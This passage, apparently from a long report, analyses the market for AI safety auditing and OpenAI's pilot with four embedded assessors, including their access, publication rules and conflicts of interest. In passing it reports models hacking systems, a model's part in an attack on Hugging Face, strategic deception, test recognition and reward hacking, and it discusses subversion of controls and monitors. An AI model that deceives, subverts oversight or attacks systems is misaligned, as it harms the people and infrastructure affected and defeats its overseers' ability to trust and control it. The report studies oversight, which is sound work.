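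The Accord could matter more for the other signatories. METR has worked with Google DeepMind and Meta, but Nvidia and xAI have less public history of working with outside safety assessors. If either hires one in the last weeks of December, the deadline would be the most likely cause, and the hire would be the clearest example so far of a company buying safety work because of a rule.

The market would still be small. If each of the six companies spent $10 million a year on outside auditors, the $60 million total would pay for about 109 people, at the rough cost of $550,000 per employee used earlier. That would be a useful addition to a field in which McAleese counted 604 technical staff, but a large consulting firm such as Accenture could take much of the business. The field would grow if such a firm trained its existing staff, but not if it hired people from METR.

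If businesses each paid $30,000 a year to monitor their agents, the low end of the earlier estimate for Apollo's Watcher, 2,000 of them would match the $60 million from six labs. If 20,000 bought monitoring, they would spend ten times as much as the labs. Investors can therefore reasonably care most about business customers, even though most of the evidence of buying comes from the labs.

The Accord's requirement for internal teams could also hurt startups, because a company that has to monitor its own models will want many of the same people as an outside auditor. If the labs recruit experienced evaluators from startups and nonprofits, they will meet the requirement without enlarging the field, and auditors may struggle to find staff just as demand for audits rises.

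### When an accident makes the sale

The Accord is also hard to classify purely as a rule. Its signatories agreed to ensure that their models do not hack or get into technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this wording to the disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and Duball says the Hugging Face attack "ignited" the latest push for safety. Alarm seems to have led to the rule, so purchases made to comply with it are also partly a result of alarm.

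Alarm and commercial demand are similarly hard to separate. Alspach quotes an executive at Presidio, a large company that sells technology to businesses, who called the attack "extremely eye-opening" and "extremely scary". If his customers feel the same, some will buy protection for their agents. They would need it because they use agents, but without the attack they might have bought it later.

The hypothetical company from the discussion of economic arguments shows why the credit is hard to divide. It refused to pay $100,000 a year for a tool that would have halved its risk of a serious failure, because the tool would have saved it only $50,000. The table shows what could change its decision.

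| What changes | Chance of failure | Company's own loss | Value of the tool | Price | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | $5M | $50,000 | $100,000 | No |
| News of an accident makes it triple its estimate of the risk | 6% | $5M | $150,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| A court ruling makes it liable for more of the harm | 2% | $15M | $150,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| It runs three times as many agents, at a fixed price | 6% | $5M | $150,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
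| It runs three times as many agents, and the price rises with use | 6% | $5M | $150,000 | $300,000 | No |

The three purchases would look identical in the seller's accounts. The last row matters because the price of some monitors, including Apollo's, rises with use. If the price triples when the number of agents triples, a company that thought the tool was a bad deal for one agent will think the same for three. Under that pricing, sellers earn more when customers who already wanted the tool add agents, and they gain new customers among firms deploying agents for the first time. Companies that had agents and rejected the tool will buy it only if they change their view of the risk or of who will pay for the damage.

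An accident can create lasting commercial demand for safeguards by exposing developers to legal claims. After the Hugging Face attack, lawyers brought a class action against OpenAI in California, according to Duball. Anthropic warned potential investors before its stock market listing that its products might lead to "significant and unpredictable legal claims". If courts make developers pay for what their agents do, labs will have a financial reason to keep buying safeguards long after the public has stopped worrying.

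The effects of agent use and alarm also multiply each other. Suppose an accident persuades one in ten firms with agents to buy a monitor. The accident produces 100 sales if 1,000 firms use agents, and 1,000 sales if 10,000 do. There would be no sales if no firms used agents, and there might be very few without an accident. Because the effect of each cause depends on the other, such sales can't meaningfully be divided into, say, 60% caused by agents and 40% by alarm.

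Sales records could still suggest whether alarm or deployment drives more of the buying. If alarm does, orders from firms of every kind should jump after an accident, and many customers should cancel after a quiet year or two. If deployment does, orders should have been rising before July 2026, fastest at the firms adding the most agents, and customers should keep paying when nothing goes wrong. Startups such as Gray Swan and Zenity could answer much of this from their monthly figures, but no safety startup has published a series that covers the months before and after the attack.

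## Four assessors inside OpenAI: does being a company change the work?

In OpenAI's November 2026 pilot, two companies, Apollo Research and Goodfire, and two nonprofits, METR and Transluce, took on the same client at about the same time. The biggest difference in their work is between the two companies. Much like the nonprofits, Apollo is testing OpenAI's claims and will report to the public, while Goodfire is mainly helping OpenAI's researchers improve their model training. An assessor's legal form seems to affect its conflicts of interest more than its work.

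### What each assessor agreed to do

All four are embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a frontier lab with access to internal models, data and staff. The table gives the known terms. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding answers or actions that score well, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training.

| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
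|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Company (PBC) | Company (PBC) | Nonprofit | Nonprofit |
| Main question | Could models covertly work against OpenAI, and would anyone notice? | What goes wrong inside models during training? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | How well do OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking? |
| Team | Six people | – | – | – |
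| Duration | Four months | – | – | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Models' internals, through Goodfire's own platform | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models with their unedited reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Payment | Generally asks clients for a market price | – | Refuses money from labs | None, but OpenAI covers computing and workspace |
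| Publication | Two public reports | Some findings as the work goes on | Findings, after redaction | One report, on released models only |
| What OpenAI may redact | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Main audience | The public | OpenAI's researchers | – | OpenAI and the public |

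Transluce published its own terms in detail. Most of the other entries come from statements by OpenAI and Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes.

Apollo's assignment consists of testing safety claims. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, explains that OpenAI uses this term for a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test. Apollo has four to examine:

1. Training did not encourage subversion, which here means a model undermining its own or its successors' alignment or the controls on them.
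2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI was using them internally.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

These claims require different evidence. Records of what training rewarded are relevant to the first, but assessing the third requires logs of what models did when OpenAI's staff used them.

METR is looking for misbehaviour that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within the one training run. It has also reached a preliminary agreement with OpenAI to assess the company's monitors.

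Transluce is checking OpenAI's internal tests. If a test detects no deception, the model may be honest or the test may be bad, and OpenAI needs to know which. Transluce can ask for more access during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

Goodfire's researchers are using its platform to monitor and debug training runs, and OpenAI's staff will use their findings to make models safer. This looks a lot like contract work to Mowshowitz. The work could still prevent more harm than a public report would, because the people who read the findings can change the training. But outsiders will learn less from it about whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough.

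### Rules on talking and publishing

OpenAI set common protocols for the pilot. They cover the scope of the work, a secure on-site environment, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication.

The rule on conversations relies on attestation, a formal statement by OpenAI that something is true. If an engineer tells Apollo over lunch that a monitor was off for a weekend, Apollo cannot publish this on the engineer's word. It can ask OpenAI to attest to it, or look for the gap in the monitoring records itself. If OpenAI declines to attest and Apollo has no access to those records, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers would not know what information was missing.

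The rule has a reasonable purpose, since the engineer might be wrong. It also gives OpenAI some control over which facts reach the public.

Redaction has a similar effect. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence even when a conclusion rests on it, though Apollo may tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This gap matters because one of those models took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

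OpenAI's September principles also give labs time to fix problems before an assessor publishes. Security researchers commonly do the same for software makers, so that attackers don't learn of a flaw before it is fixed. There is less reason to wait when an assessor finds that a model deceives its developer, because outsiders may have no way to exploit that.

These terms are looser than OpenAI's earlier ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes its contracts at the time, which required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything from the work. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for an open model, gpt-oss-120b, under a nondisclosure agreement of this kind. It made 17 recommendations, but it needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post describing the review. METR takes no money from labs, but OpenAI could still demand control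 over publication because it had the information METR needed.

When Transluce and OpenAI disagree, Transluce goes first to its contact at the company. It can then appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which it can also approach directly. The committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted report.

However, the committee is part of the same organisation. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a web page critical of the company, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the business. A director on both boards has to weigh an assessor's complaint about the company against the company's interests.

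### What an assessor stands to lose

An assessor has a conflict of interest when it would gain more from one conclusion than another. It may never act on the conflict, but readers of a mild report cannot tell whether the model was safe or the assessor wanted to please the developer.

In its 2025 post, OpenAI promised never to make payment depend on an assessment's results. That removes the most direct conflict of interest, but an assessor may still hope to sell the lab other products. Suppose a startup charges a lab $500,000 for an assessment and hopes to sell it a $3 million monitoring platform. If a harsh report would cut the chance of that sale from 50% to 25%, writing it would cost the startup $750,000 in expected revenue, more than the assessment fee.

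A possible acquisition raises the stakes much further. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for at least $3.75 billion more than the startup's February valuation. If a harsh report lowered the chance of such a sale by one percentage point, it would cost Goodfire's shareholders $37.5 million on average. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. That suggests price is not Goodfire's only concern, but OpenAI could make another offer.

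Goodfire also has a conflict that could bias it against OpenAI. Anthropic, which invested in Goodfire's Series A, competes with OpenAI and might benefit from a finding that made OpenAI look careless. Bak-Coleman notes that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard would require Goodfire to disclose the stake, if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar the work on that ground alone. He compares this with the rules for panels that write medical guidelines at the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology. Panel members with ties to the maker of a competing drug can discuss a drug but cannot vote on the recommendations it affects.

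Apollo Research depends on OpenAI in a more ordinary way, as a client. Apollo lists 16 assessments it has done for developers' system cards since August 2024, 12 of them for OpenAI. The list does not show what each client paid, but Apollo would lose much of this work if it lost OpenAI.

Nonprofits avoid the conflicts that come from having shares to sell, but their staff can still have conflicts of interest. METR disclosed that one of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company. Bak-Coleman found that another METR researcher had left OpenAI and then worked on a report that covered the company. He also found that a co-author of a Transluce report on an OpenAI model's behaviour had earlier consulted for OpenAI.

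He objects that the forum's standard covers only whether evaluators currently work for the developer or a direct competitor. The journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are required waits before someone moves between evaluator and developer. How much these waits help depends on whom they cover and how long they last, since a month would do little to discourage an evaluator who hoped to quadruple their salary.

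### The auditor in finance

Financial audit has a similar conflict, because companies pay the auditors who check their accounts. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that Enron later admitted had overstated its profits.

A large firm such as Accenture may be less independent than its size suggests, because the partner who manages a client may depend on that client even if the firm does not. Enron, for example, provided less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide income.

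After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors must hire them and set their fees. The auditor may not keep the client's books, design its financial systems or sell it several other services. A firm cannot audit a company whose finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the past year. The law created a regulator to inspect auditors, and other rules stop them from owning shares in their clients.

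Goodfire would have trouble under rules like these. If it helps debug a training run, it cannot be a neutral judge of whether that run went well, just as accountants should not audit books they kept. The same would be true of a nonprofit doing the same work. Apollo's separate work helping OpenAI fix weaknesses in its coding agents' safeguards would raise the same problem if Apollo later assessed the repaired safeguards.

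An auditor also has a power that the four assessors lack. If a company withholds important records, the auditor can refuse to give an opinion on its accounts, and US regulators will then reject the accounts if the company is listed. The company therefore has a strong reason to hand the records over. Apollo can announce that it did not see enough to reach a conclusion, but OpenAI can still train and sell its models. As Mowshowitz points out, nobody was forcing OpenAI to run the pilot.

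### "Employee-like" access

In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The pilot gives them less, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and their questions but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise.

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That could deter employees with the most worrying information, who may not want OpenAI to know they got in touch.

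Tomek Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise". He had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He may hold a grudge, because OpenAI had fired him and two other safety employees that autumn, but few people know more about how outside evaluators work there. All three fired employees had warned that the company might retreat from its promise.

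OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Access could grow, since OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027.

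GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published between Altman's promise and the pilot, recommends that assessments be continuous, that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and that they have a clear route for raising disputes. Transluce has such a route, but six weeks is far from continuous. The paper also recommends that assessors examine the security controls and permissions of agents that labs use internally, which is not the main focus of any of the four assignments.

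Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued in September that evaluators need the same access as employees, but in November Apollo accepted less from OpenAI. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had said beforehand that the terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. It called the arrangement a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations and insisted on the right to describe the pilot's limits in public.

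Apollo used that right within three weeks. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). If so, Apollo could address at most part of its first claim and would have no logs of internal use to test the third. Nightingale also judged the access offered insufficient for the claims Apollo was supposed to assess.

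Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access that OpenAI had intended to give. He was "disappointed at this attempt to influence decision making" while talks were continuing. Apollo may still get what it expected. But it criticised the client behind three-quarters of its listed assessments, at some risk to its business, which is evidence that a company won't always keep quiet to protect its income.

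Apollo also had commercial reasons to speak up. An assessor that endorsed a conclusion without enough evidence would be worth less to future clients. Reputation can therefore push a company towards independence, provided its other clients want a credible assessment, not just a favourable one.

### Findings a developer would rather not read

The clearest recent example of an independent finding is METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

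Anthropic gave METR examples that were redacted from the public version of the review. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Readers cannot check this judgement because they cannot see the examples.

Sixteen days later METR published another assessment of Anthropic, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. NPR reports that its findings prompted concern in the field. Criticism evidently did not end METR's access immediately, though much of the second assessment was probably finished before the first came out.

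METR's refusal of labs' money may have made such criticism easier, but Apollo has published unwelcome findings too. In May 2025, as a nonprofit, it found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. A year later, as a company, it reported that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had seen. In February 2026, about two weeks after announcing its conversion, it declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

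Apollo's record before and after its conversion is in some ways a better comparison than the pilot, because the organisation and much of its work stayed the same. Its last three assessments of OpenAI models, from March to July 2026, were all fairly reassuring, as were two of its last three before the conversion, so there is no obvious change. But the models also changed, and six assessments since January are too few to reveal a slight softening.

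### Legal form and assignment

In the pilot, an assessor's legal form affects what it could gain from OpenAI. Goodfire's shareholders could sell the company to OpenAI, and Apollo's shareholders benefit if Apollo keeps OpenAI as a client. METR and Transluce have no shareholders, and neither is taking money from OpenAI for this work.

Access and publication depend more on the assignment than on whether the assessor is a company. OpenAI gave METR data from one training run because METR is studying that run, and it gave Transluce its internal tests because Transluce is judging them. Apollo and Transluce both accepted less access than Altman had promised, said so openly, and agreed to let OpenAI request redactions. Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but a nonprofit hired to debug training would probably have the same readers.

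Goodfire's expertise in interpretability is a simpler explanation for why OpenAI gave it this work than the possibility that a company seemed a more natural contractor. Even if OpenAI had assigned the four jobs at random, a company would have received the debugging job half the time. A perfect split by legal form would not prove much either. If two of the four assessors had published freely and the other two had not, that division would match legal form by chance one time in three.

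OpenAI also chose all four, and it must approve each staff member Transluce sends. It may have passed over companies or nonprofits that would have demanded more access or refused redactions. The pilot is therefore only weak evidence about companies and nonprofits in general. A stronger test would have someone other than the lab choose a company and a nonprofit, give both the same access to the same training run, and compare their reports.
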